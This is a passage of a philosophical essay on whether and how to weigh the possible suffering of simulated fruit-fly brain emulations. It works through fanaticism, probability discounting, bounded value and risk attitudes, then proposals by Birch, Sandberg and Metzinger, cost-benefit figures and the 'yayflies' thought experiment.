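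It is harder to say whether acting on a one in a million chance is fanatical. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that wearing a seat belt isn't fanatical, although it rarely makes a difference. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees, but explains that people wear seat belts to reduce an overall risk, which doesn't justify arbitrary sacrifices at one in a million odds. If each of 20,000 car journeys carries a one in a million risk of a serious crash, the risk over all of them is about 2%. The chances that simulations are sentient add up in the same way only if they are independent, so the comparison with seat belts fails if all the simulations share the same uncertainty.

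### A chain of batches

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why fanaticism is hard to avoid. In its story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal. The person accepts 50,000 of them and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

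We can build a similar chain from batches of painful simulations. Suppose that an engineer can prevent only one batch, and that in each batch either all the runs are sentient or none are.

1. The starting batch has 1,000 runs, all certainly sentient.
2. The next batch uses a slightly simpler model, which is 99% likely to be sentient. It has 10,000 runs.
3. With each further step, the model becomes simpler, the probability of sentience falls by another 1% of its value, and the number of runs grows tenfold.
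4. After 2,292 steps, the probability is just below one in ten billion, and the number of runs is 1 followed by 2,295 zeros.
5. If it is always better to prevent the next batch than the one before it, it is better to prevent the last batch than the first.

Anyone who accepts step 5 accepts fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. The alternative, which they call timidity, is to reject one of the steps. The engineer would then have to say that, at some point, a 1% fall in probability matters more than any increase in the number of flies, even a trillionfold one. The only other option is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

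The previous section used a similar chain to get from severe pain to slight discomfort. Someone could break that chain by claiming that pain changes in kind somewhere along the way. A similar claim about probabilities is less plausible, because there is no natural dividing line between one and zero.

But nobody could run most of these batches. After 47 steps there would be 10⁵⁰ runs, and the probability would still be 62%. An engineer could accept every step that is physically possible and refuse only later ones. If the number of runs grew by just 2% at each step, the chain would reach a probability of one in ten billion with far fewer runs, about 5 × 10²². However, 2% more runs for a 1% fall in probability is less obviously an improvement, and a cautious person might decline it. The chain is therefore a stronger argument for fanaticism in principle than for making sacrifices over tiny probabilities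 in practice.

### What it costs to refuse

Many people reject fanaticism simply because it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people treat 1% as zero, their feeling that one in ten billion is zero is weak evidence against fanaticism.

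Refusing a step also leads to odd choices in cases that don't involve tiny probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a machine with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer can raise that number to 10,000, but in 1% of the cases where the machine would have saved 1,000, it would then save only 999. This looks like a clear improvement. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller one by one. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who thinks no number of lives could justify lowering the chance from 10% to 9.9% must object to at least one of these changes.

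In Wilkinson's next argument, someone would let a person have a mild headache for a one in ten billion chance of sparing a huge number of flies, but wouldn't let a person suffer a year of severe pain for the same chance, however many flies it might spare. If we multiply everything at stake in the first choice by the same large number, the headache becomes as bad as the year of pain and the number of flies grows in proportion. The decision-maker's preference then reverses, although only the scale has changed.

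They could avoid the reversal by refusing to accept even the mildest headache. But then there must be two almost identical probabilities, somewhere between certainty and one in ten billion, where no harm at the lower probability, however great, outweighs a trivial harm at the higher one.

Wilkinson's final arguments involve events that our choices can't affect. He argues that some ways of rejecting fanaticism make the decision to spare some flies depend on how many animals suffered in ancient Egypt, which would be strange. Someone could avoid this by insisting that fixed background facts never change which option is better, but uncertainty about those facts would still cause a problem. While historians know little about life in the ancient Indus Valley, a person who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer a risky option to a safe one, even though they know they would stop preferring it whatever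 historians discovered.

### Do these arguments work?

Russell thinks these arguments prove less than they seem to, because the principles behind them conflict with fanaticism when applied generally. One of these principles is that distant events we can't affect shouldn't change which option is better. Russell tests it with three lotteries for creating happy lives. In lottery W, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. This creates two happy lives if it takes one flip, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities as W, but each possible outcome has one life fewer, so W is better than either.

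Suppose there is one lottery here and another in a distant galaxy. If distant events don't matter, having W in both places must be better than having X here and Y there. Russell links the lotteries with a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap roles. Either way, X and Y together create exactly as many lives as W in both places, so the supposedly better pair is no better whatever the outcome.

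Russell doesn't think restricting the principle to lotteries with finitely many outcomes solves this. The restricted principle avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism, but it is hard to see why distant events should be irrelevant only when the lotteries are finite.

The Indus Valley argument has a similar problem. It relies on the principle that one option can't be better than another if it would stop being better no matter what we learned. But fanaticism implies that some gambles are better than all their possible results. Given two such gambles, you would prefer the second once you learned the result of the first, whatever it was. This can be true even if the first was slightly better beforehand, so fanaticism is inconsistent with the principle used to support it.

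Fanaticism also has a problem with infinite rewards. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if a tiny chance of a large enough finite reward is better than any sure reward, the same chance of an infinite reward must be better too. A fanatic who worries about simulations should therefore give up any finite good to avoid the slightest chance of endless suffering in a computer.

Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* has since defended the argument about distant events against Russell's objections. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. It seems reasonable to reject fanaticism, but anyone who does needs another rule for handling small probabilities.

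### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest rule is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, the philosopher Bradley Monton recommends this however much is at stake, because people who maximise expected value can needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". According to Wilkinson, Monton argues partly that we live only once and don't make enough decisions for our luck to even out. Wilkinson replies that moral decisions are different, because many people make them and an unlikely bet will eventually succeed for someone. That reply is weak for simulated flies, because decisions about them share the same uncertainty and luck doesn't even out across such decisions.

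The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that people can't calculate with perfect precision, so a rule that lets them ignore impossible outcomes must also let them ignore nearly impossible ones. Wilkinson objects that the same reasoning applies to the new limit. If we may ignore outcomes with a probability below one in a million, the same allowance for imprecision lets us ignore those at two in a million, then three, and eventually all outcomes.

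Philosophers also disagree about how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. Most of the limits they have suggested fall between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long used one in a thousand when they argued that people should give some moral consideration to any being with at least that chance of being conscious. They chose a high limit to be generous to sceptics, and think the right one is much lower. Under their limit, a simulated fly deserves consideration if its chance of being conscious is 1 in 22, but not if it is 1 in 2,200, the figure used in the comparison with insect farms.

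A harder problem is deciding what the limit applies to. Pruss (2022) imagines a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, but each payout is so unlikely that someone who ignores small probabilities would ignore them all. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects more generally that such rules depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose 50 rival theories each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of being right, and each implies that a simulated fly is sentient. Each theory falls below a limit of 1 in 1,000, but the chance that one of them is right is 1 in 400, which is above the limit.

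The number of runs creates the same difficulty. Suppose p is one in a million and the limit is one in a thousand. The table shows the chance that at least one run is sentient.

| Whose runs we count | Number of runs | Independent chances | Shared uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single run | 1 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| One hobbyist | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| One laboratory | 100,000 | about 1 in 10 | 1 in a million |
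| The whole world | 1 billion | practically certain | 1 in a million |

If the chances are independent, the combined probability passes the limit at 1,001 runs. The hobbyist is therefore allowed to ignore the risk, but the laboratory is not. If ten million hobbyists each did 100 runs, each would be allowed to ignore the risk, although together they would almost certainly create about 1,000 sentient flies.

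If the uncertainty is entirely shared, no number of runs passes the limit. If it is partly shared, the result depends on q, the probability that the common conditions allow sentience. Suppose q is 1 in 100 and, if the conditions do allow sentience, each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being sentient. The probability that at least one run is sentient then passes the limit after 1,054 runs. If q is below 1 in 1,000, it never does.

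In *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, Kosonen uses a mismatch of this kind to block an argument for the repugnant conclusion. That argument assumes that if a gamble is better for each person, it is better overall. This can fail if we ignore a probability when considering one person but not when considering the whole population. The same mismatch means that the rule gives no answer to someone deciding whether to run simulations until they choose whether to apply it to individuals or to the whole population.

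The least arbitrary choice is probably to count everything a decision affects. But then a laboratory could avoid the limit by splitting one decision about 100,000 runs into 1,000 decisions about 100 runs each.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version of the rule. We rank the outcomes from worst to best, cut off a small share of the probability at each end, and average the rest, instead of ignoring each unlikely outcome separately. We use the ends only to break ties. This handles Pruss's game because most of the payouts are in the middle.

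A sharp cut-off still leads to strange results. If the cut-off is 1 in 1,000, a 1 in 1,001 chance that a trillion flies are in agony matters less than a 1 in 999 chance that one fly is slightly uncomfortable. Above the cut-off, the rule also allows what it was meant to prevent, because a 1 in 999 chance of sparing enough flies outweighs any guaranteed benefit to people.

### Putting a limit on value

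We could instead keep counting small probabilities but deny that the value at stake can grow without limit. To test this and the remaining rules, suppose a computer is about to run ten billion simulations. Each lasts an hour of simulated time and has a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient. A sentient run would be slightly unpleasant, with a value of −0.001 a minute. An engineer can either stop the runs or relieve one person of an hour-long moderate headache.

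If every run is sentient, the flies' discomfort adds up to 600 million minutes of headache, or more than 1,100 years. Multiplying by the one-in-a-million chance that they are sentient gives an expected 600 minutes, compared with 60 for the person. Maximising expected value therefore means stopping the runs.

Now suppose that no amount of suffering can count for more than B, which we set at 10 million minutes of headache. One way to model this is

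badness = B × (1 − e^(−x/B))

where x is the ordinary total. For small totals, badness is almost equal to x. As x grows, each additional minute counts for less, and badness never exceeds B.

With shared uncertainty, there is a one in a million chance that all ten billion runs are sentient. If they are, x reaches B at about 167 million runs, and by then an extra run counts for only 37% as much as the first. An extra run counts for 5% as much after 500 million and practically nothing after 1.7 billion, so the remaining eight billion or so barely add to the badness. The total is close to B, and a one in a million chance of it is as bad as 10 minutes of headache, so the engineer should help the person.

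If each run's chance of being sentient is independent of the others, about 10,000 runs would be sentient. Their total of 600 minutes is far below the limit, so nearly all of it counts, and the engineer should stop the runs.

This works only if B applies to what the engineer's decision can change. If it applied to all the suffering in the world, 10 million minutes would be far too low. One minute of headache for every living person comes to about eight billion minutes, far above that limit, so the person's headache would count for nothing either. A limit high enough for the whole world would have no effect on the simulations, and stopping them would again be worth 600 minutes. But if the limit applies to each decision, we can get around it by splitting the decision up. If sixty engineers were each responsible for 167 million runs, much more would be at stake in total than if one engineer were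 responsible for all ten billion.

Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the badness of suffering has a limit, since additional years of misery don't seem to become less bad. They also show that limits on value, which people adopt to avoid acting on remote possibilities, can give them reason to act on such possibilities. In one example, historians in a utopia are almost certain that its past was wonderful. If it was, the world is already close to the greatest possible value, and helping everyone alive hardly improves it. It could then be better to help just a few people in a way that works only if a wild conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true.

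### Which outcome do we fear?

A risk-averse person might help the person with the headache, because stopping the simulations will probably achieve nothing, or might stop the simulations out of a greater fear of allowing a disaster. An earlier section described two rules that Rethink Priorities uses to model these attitudes, both based on squaring probabilities.

Under the rule for people who dislike achieving nothing, stopping the ten billion runs is worth as much as preventing 0.0006 minutes of headache if the runs share the same uncertainty, and 597 minutes if their chances are independent.

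This rule still allows fanaticism. Under expected value, a billion runs with shared uncertainty matter as much as the person's headache. Squaring the probability raises that number to a million billion, but any more runs than that still outweigh the headache. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, which also adjusts probabilities. Unless value has a limit, a large enough number makes up for any adjustment that leaves the probability above zero.

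Under the rule for people who most fear the worst outcome, the simulations count as 1,200 minutes of headache if the uncertainty is shared and 603 if the chances are independent.

Advice to "err on the side of caution" can't tell us which attitude to adopt until we decide which mistake would be worse. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use fishing as an example. If we most want to avoid hurting fish, caution means restricting fishing on suggestive evidence that fish feel pain. But if we most want to avoid harming people or limiting their freedom, it means waiting for stronger evidence. They also ask whether it is more cautious to let a runaway trolley hit your neighbour or a colony of ten million ants. Similarly, someone who says that caution requires stopping the simulations is assuming that wrongly continuing them would be worse than wrongly stopping them.

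A dislike of unknown probabilities can support either stopping the runs or letting them continue. Many people would rather bet on drawing red from an urn that they know is half red than from one with an unknown mixture. We are similarly unsure about simulated flies, for which p could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 140 million to 1 in 22. Someone who judges an act by the least good it might be expected to do would use the low figure, which makes stopping the runs equivalent to preventing about four minutes of headache. Someone who judges an act by the most harm it might be expected to allow would use the high figure, which gives about 52 years of headache.

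Another option is to average the possible values of p, as in an earlier section. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* shows how this could work. It treats a person who can't settle on a probability as divided between several models, each of which gives an exact probability.

### One case, several rules

The table shows what the engineer should do under each rule. The figures give the value of stopping the ten billion runs, in minutes of headache. Helping the person is worth 60 minutes. The last two rows use the range for p instead of one in a million.

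| Rule | Independent chances | Shared uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | stop the runs (600) | stop the runs (600) |
| Ignore each run whose chance of sentience is below one in a thousand | help the person (0) | help the person (0) |
| Ignore all the runs if the chance that any is sentient is below one in a thousand | stop the runs (about 600) | help the person (0) |
| Limit what one decision can be worth to 10 million minutes | stop the runs (about 600) | help the person (10) |
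| Avoid achieving nothing | stop the runs (597) | help the person (0.0006) |
| Avoid the worst outcome | stop the runs (603) | stop the runs (1,200) |
| Use the lowest plausible p | help the person (about 4) | help the person (about 4) |
| Use the highest plausible p | stop the runs (27 million) | stop the runs (27 million) |

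## What should people who run these simulations do?

A million one-minute runs of the standard fly model add up to about 1.9 fly-years, which one gaming graphics card could simulate in 16 months with a little over $300 of electricity. A laboratory might do this to see how the network responds to many stimuli, and a hobbyist might do it to train a better Mario player. Philosophers have proposed several rules for such work, though they mostly had more faithful copies of brains in mind.

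### Precautions in proportion to the risk

Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, argues that we have a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering. He counts suffering as gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if the people responsible haven't taken proportionate precautions. It is reckless to put a sentience candidate at risk without asking what precautions would be proportionate. A precaution fails his test of proportionality if a less harmful one would reduce the risk enough.

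Birch applies this to emulated animals. A complete emulation of the worm would not be a candidate, because the living worm isn't one. A complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect would be a candidate if it behaved in the ways that make living insects candidates. Birch would also count insect-like creatures that evolved inside a computer and began to tend their wounds or avoid places where they had been hurt. The standard fly model can't learn to avoid anything, so it isn't yet a candidate on this test.

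Birch adds that we can take an emulated animal's behaviour at face value, because the animal has no information about what people find convincing. That may be true of a bare emulation, but not of Eon Systems' fly, whose separate walking controllers imitate real flies.

Regulators shouldn't wait for the first candidate, in Birch's view. His "run-ahead principle" says that rules should always be somewhat stricter than current technology warrants, to allow for where it could credibly go next. He proposes licences for companies that try to create artificial sentience candidates, or whose work carries even a small risk of doing so. To get one, a company would have to follow a code of practice, which might require it to:

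1. explain why the benefits of the work could justify the risks;
2. submit this explanation to an independent panel;
3. immediately publish any behaviour that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal;
4. disclose how many candidates it is creating, and of what kind.

A company planning a million fly simulations might therefore need a panel's approval before starting. The proposal covers only companies, so a hobbyist with the same plan probably wouldn't need approval. This gap is awkward because hobbyists have probably simulated more fly time than laboratories have.

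### Treating the copy like the original

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for virtual animals. As BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* explains it, we should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal, and treat it accordingly. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail.

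For flies, this rule requires very little. Even strict laboratory standards place few restrictions on what researchers do to invertebrates, as an article on the website MacSurfer points out, so someone who treated a simulated fly as laboratories treat living ones could do almost anything to it. Equal legal treatment would not protect a simulation if the law doesn't protect the animal. Birch has a similar worry about the philosopher Susan Schneider's proposal to give possibly conscious AI the same legal protection as other sentient beings.

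Sandberg's practical suggestions go further than the rule. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he recommends giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. He also thinks virtual surroundings might be too boring and need improving, according to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*. The standard fly model has nothing for a painkiller to act on, because it leaves out nearly all of a neuron's chemistry. The closest equivalent would be to silence the neurons that detect heat and injury.

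### A ban until 2050

Metzinger (2021) goes much further in *Artificial Suffering*, calling for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or indirectly and knowingly risks" artificial consciousness. He argues that nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons, and that creating artificial suffering could add to it dramatically and irrevocably. During the ban, researchers would study what suffering is, and the ban could be repealed early or extended depending on what they found.

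The word "knowingly" has an odd effect here. Someone who is certain that simulated flies feel nothing isn't knowingly risking anything and could go ahead with the million runs, while someone who has thought about the question and sees a one-in-a-million chance that they feel something might have to stop. Birch objects that recklessness doesn't usually depend on what the person believes, and gives the example of a drunk driver who is sure he is driving safely.

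Without that word, the ban needs another boundary. Birch considers one that would cover anyone who emulates a sentience candidate's nervous system neuron by neuron or evolves virtual nervous systems. The laboratory, the hobbyist, and modellers who use evolutionary search on small worm circuits would probably all have to stop. Birch thinks a moratorium deserves discussion, but he prefers to develop codes of practice while research continues.

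Metzinger also says that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, has negative states that it experiences as its own, and cannot recognise those states as mere representations. On this account, blocking any one of these conditions would prevent suffering. But nobody knows which part of a fly's wiring, if any, represents the fly to itself, so a programmer wouldn't know what to remove from a simulated fly.

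It is unclear whether any ethics board, funder or emulation group had adopted a rule for simulated invertebrates by late 2026. Carboncopies, a brain emulation organisation, lists the discarding of imperfect emulations during model selection as an ethical issue, which is relevant to evolutionary searches but isn't a rule. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that protecting emulated minds, including animal ones, depends more on good institutions than on individual ethics, and that several competing institutions would protect them better than a central authority. For flies, the maintainers of the shared code may be best placed to act, because one change to its default settings would affect more runs than a rule that each user had to find and follow.

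### Which measures are worth the cost?

To compare a measure's cost with its benefit, we need a price for suffering. Suppose that preventing an hour of moderate headache is worth $10, and that a simulated fly, if sentient, has a welfare of −0.001 a minute, as in earlier examples. If the flies are sentient, the million runs contain as much suffering as 1,000 minutes of moderate headache.

| Chance that a run is sentient | Expected suffering in a million one-minute runs | Value of preventing all of it |
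|---|---|---|
| 1 in 22 | 45 minutes of headache | about $7.50 |
| 1 in 2,200 | 27 seconds | about 8 cents |
| 1 in 140 million | less than a thousandth of a second | practically nothing |

These are small sums even for someone who sympathises with the flies. If a simulated fly's welfare were at the top of the range that Rethink Priorities gives for black soldier flies, the sums would be 200 times larger, and the first would be about $1,500. Most of the measures worth taking therefore cost almost nothing or save money.

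*Doing fewer runs* often saves money. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a stimulus makes a particular neuron fire. If the true rate is f, the typical error after n independent runs is

√(f(1 − f) / n)

When f is one half, 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.5 percentage points, and a million runs reduce it to 0.05. Few questions about a model this crude need the extra precision. Stopping at 10,000 would save 99% of the electricity and nearly all of the 16 months, so it makes sense even for someone who sets p at zero.

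*Shorter runs* save money in the same way. An evolutionary search can stop simulating a worm once it can no longer score well. A game can replay saved responses, as *FlyJack* does, instead of simulating the brain again, and a demonstration can stop when nobody is watching. Research on slow processes is an exception, because a shorter run would miss them.

*Leaving out punishment signals* usually takes a few lines of code. Stimulating the punishment neurons in the standard fly model probably doesn't hurt it, but if a game works equally well without the signal, nothing is lost by leaving it out. Silencing the neurons that detect injury is just as easy when the experiment is about taste or vision. A study of how flies respond to injury needs those neurons, so silencing them there would be justified only if p were fairly high.

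*Partial models* need less computing power and are probably less likely to be sentient. Someone who studies how worms steer towards salt may need only a small circuit. The scientific risk is that neurons outside the circuit may affect the result. A sensible compromise is to search for solutions with the small circuit and then test the best few in the whole network.

*Records* are also easy to keep. If the million runs are done in batches of 32, a program can write one line per batch with the model, the inputs and the simulated time, for a total of 31,250 lines, or about three megabytes. These records would replace guesses about T with a measurement, though they wouldn't prevent any suffering. Record-keeping is also the part of Birch's code that a hobbyist could adopt immediately.

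A separate ethics review is much harder to justify. If five people each spend two hours on the application, at $30 an hour, the review costs $300, which is 40 times the highest figure in the table. Keeping models crude by leaving out learning and hormones could be a far greater loss, because those features would do the most to make a simulated fly useful to science.

Birch could fairly reply that these sums cover only today's models. A billion one-minute runs of a better model, with a one in ten chance of being sentient, would contain as much expected suffering as 100,000 minutes of headache. Preventing that would be worth about $17,000, so a $300 review would be easy to justify. This suggests requiring a review only above a certain amount of simulated time, with a lower threshold for more faithful models. Such a rule would work only if people had already started keeping records.

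### The costs of caution

Discouraging simulations could increase the suffering of living flies. In the forum exchange that Braathen started in March 2026, a participant called akash wrote that replacing the billions of live fruit flies in laboratories with simulations would be a huge win for animal welfare. Collins (2018) argued in *The case for emulating insect brains* that emulations would allow very fast "virtual lesion studies", in which researchers disable part of a brain and see what changes.

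The welfare gain from such a replacement could be large. If a living fly has a 45% chance of being sentient and a simulated one has a 1 in 2,200 chance, then 1,000 minutes of simulation carry about the same expected suffering as one minute of the same experiment on a living fly. A researcher could replace a ten-day experiment on one fly with up to 27 years of simulated time without increasing expected suffering. With the sympathiser's inputs, the limit would be 200 days.

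However, a simulation can replace an experiment only if researchers can trust its results. Sandberg has pointed out that building accurate simulations will probably require tests on laboratory animals first. Simulations also produce new predictions, which researchers may want to check in living flies. Over the next few years, simulations could easily increase the number of flies that laboratories use.

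Concern for simulated flies may also take attention away from animals that are more likely to suffer. Birch warns that this could happen if people wrongly attribute sentience to AI. Publicity adds to the risk. Another participant in the forum exchange, Mo Putera, quoted a comment that Eon's careful explanation would have reached only a few hundred neuroscientists, while the claim to have uploaded a fly reached millions. The measures that take only minutes hardly compete with other causes, but a campaign to license fly simulations would compete with campaigns about insect farms, where far more is at stake.

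Compulsory rules, unlike voluntary measures, also limit people's freedom. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that John Stuart Mill allowed society to restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others, and that we would lose many freedoms if speculative harms were enough. Enforcing a limit on fly simulations would mean checking what people run on their own computers, a serious intrusion to prevent a few seconds of expected headache.

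### Respect without a halt

Webb thinks it would be absurd and inconsistent to stop the simulations when people have bred, anaesthetised and used many millions of living fruit flies for both serious and frivolous purposes. Webb thinks people should instead begin to practise respect, gratitude and even forgiveness in small ways. Webb takes the same view of meat, and can accept killing farm animals for food as long as the people who eat them don't take it for granted.

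A ritual of gratitude takes no more effort for a million runs than for one, and it doesn't depend on p. It does nothing for the fly, because the programmer's gratitude doesn't make a painful run hurt less. But it could affect how people treat later simulations. Webb asks what will happen when the connectome comes from a cat or a human baby, and people who have learned to take simulated flies seriously may be readier for that. The ritual could also make them less ready if it let them feel that they had already done enough.

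### Computers full of happy flies

If bad runs count against simulating flies, good runs should count in favour. In *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, Schwitzgebel (2025) discusses an example from Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, in which someone engineers a gnat to spend its few hours of adult life in intense joy. A self-sustaining system at sea produces these "yayflies" in enormous numbers. One character suggests it would be tidier to model a yayfly on a computer and turn up its pleasure by a trillion trillion trillion trillion.

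Schwitzgebel shows that even a person who doubts that insects feel anything may have to favour the yayflies. The calculation assumes that:

- a yayfly has a 0.1% chance of being sentient;
- if it is, its life contains a millionth of the pleasure in a human life;
- the resources that support one person for a day could produce 100 million yayflies;
- a person lives for 100,000 days, a generous rounding up.

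The expected pleasure is then

0.001 × 0.000001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 = 10,000

human lifetimes' worth, compared with one for the person. (The post gives the answer as 1,000, which is a slip.) Schwitzgebel invites readers who find this conclusion wrong to consider that classical utilitarianism may be mistaken.

Braathen's question about running millions of flies in ideal conditions has the same structure, but the numbers are much less favourable. Running one fly for a year on a gaming card uses about $170 of electricity, so $50 a day would run about 107 flies. If each has a 1 in 2,200 chance of being sentient and would enjoy +0.001 a minute, their combined expected happiness over a day equals about four seconds of a good human life. Keeping a person alive and well for the day is a far better use of the $50.

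That could change. With the most efficient hardware considered earlier, at about $4 a fly-year, the four seconds would become about three minutes. If people also became as confident about the simulated fly as they are about a living one (45%), the flies' expected happiness would equal about two days of a good human life for every day the simulation ran. A model that justified such confidence would probably need more computation, but the gap could still close.

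Nobody currently knows how to make simulated flies happy. An obvious attempt would be to stimulate their sugar-sensing neurons continuously, which is roughly what engineers already do to test their hardware. Intensifying any pleasure would be even harder, because the standard model has no variable for pleasure and the pause after each spike limits each neuron to about 450 spikes a second.

Someone can accept a duty not to harm simulated flies without accepting a duty to create happy ones. Birch's principles forbid causing gratuitous suffering but don't cover producing pleasure. Metzinger likewise gives reducing suffering priority over increasing happiness.

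A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post thinks that even people who reject utilitarianism must favour the yayflies if they believe that pleasure is good for those who feel it, that promoting welfare is important, and that more welfare is better. But this follows only if promoting welfare includes creating new beings to enjoy it. A doctor can devote a career to patients' welfare without thinking that people should have as many children as possible.

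Runs that could be either pleasant or unpleasant are a harder problem. Suppose a run has a 99% chance of being pleasant, at +0.001 a minute, and a 1% chance of being unpleasant, at −0.001. If the happiness we create counts for nothing, the run's expected value is −0.00001 a minute, and any run with some chance of being unpleasant counts as a harm. Counting created happiness at a tenth of its full value makes this run worthwhile again, but it also brings back the case for filling computers with happy flies. We would just need ten times as many flies for the same benefit.

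Birch's duty avoids both results because it forbids only gratuitous suffering. Someone who has a defensible reason to simulate flies and takes proportionate precautions does nothing wrong, even if some runs turn out to be unpleasant for the flies. The duty doesn't require anyone to start a run for the fly's sake. The reason has to be something else, such as research or entertainment, and Birch would ask a panel of citizens to decide whether making a simulated fly play Doom is a good enough reason.
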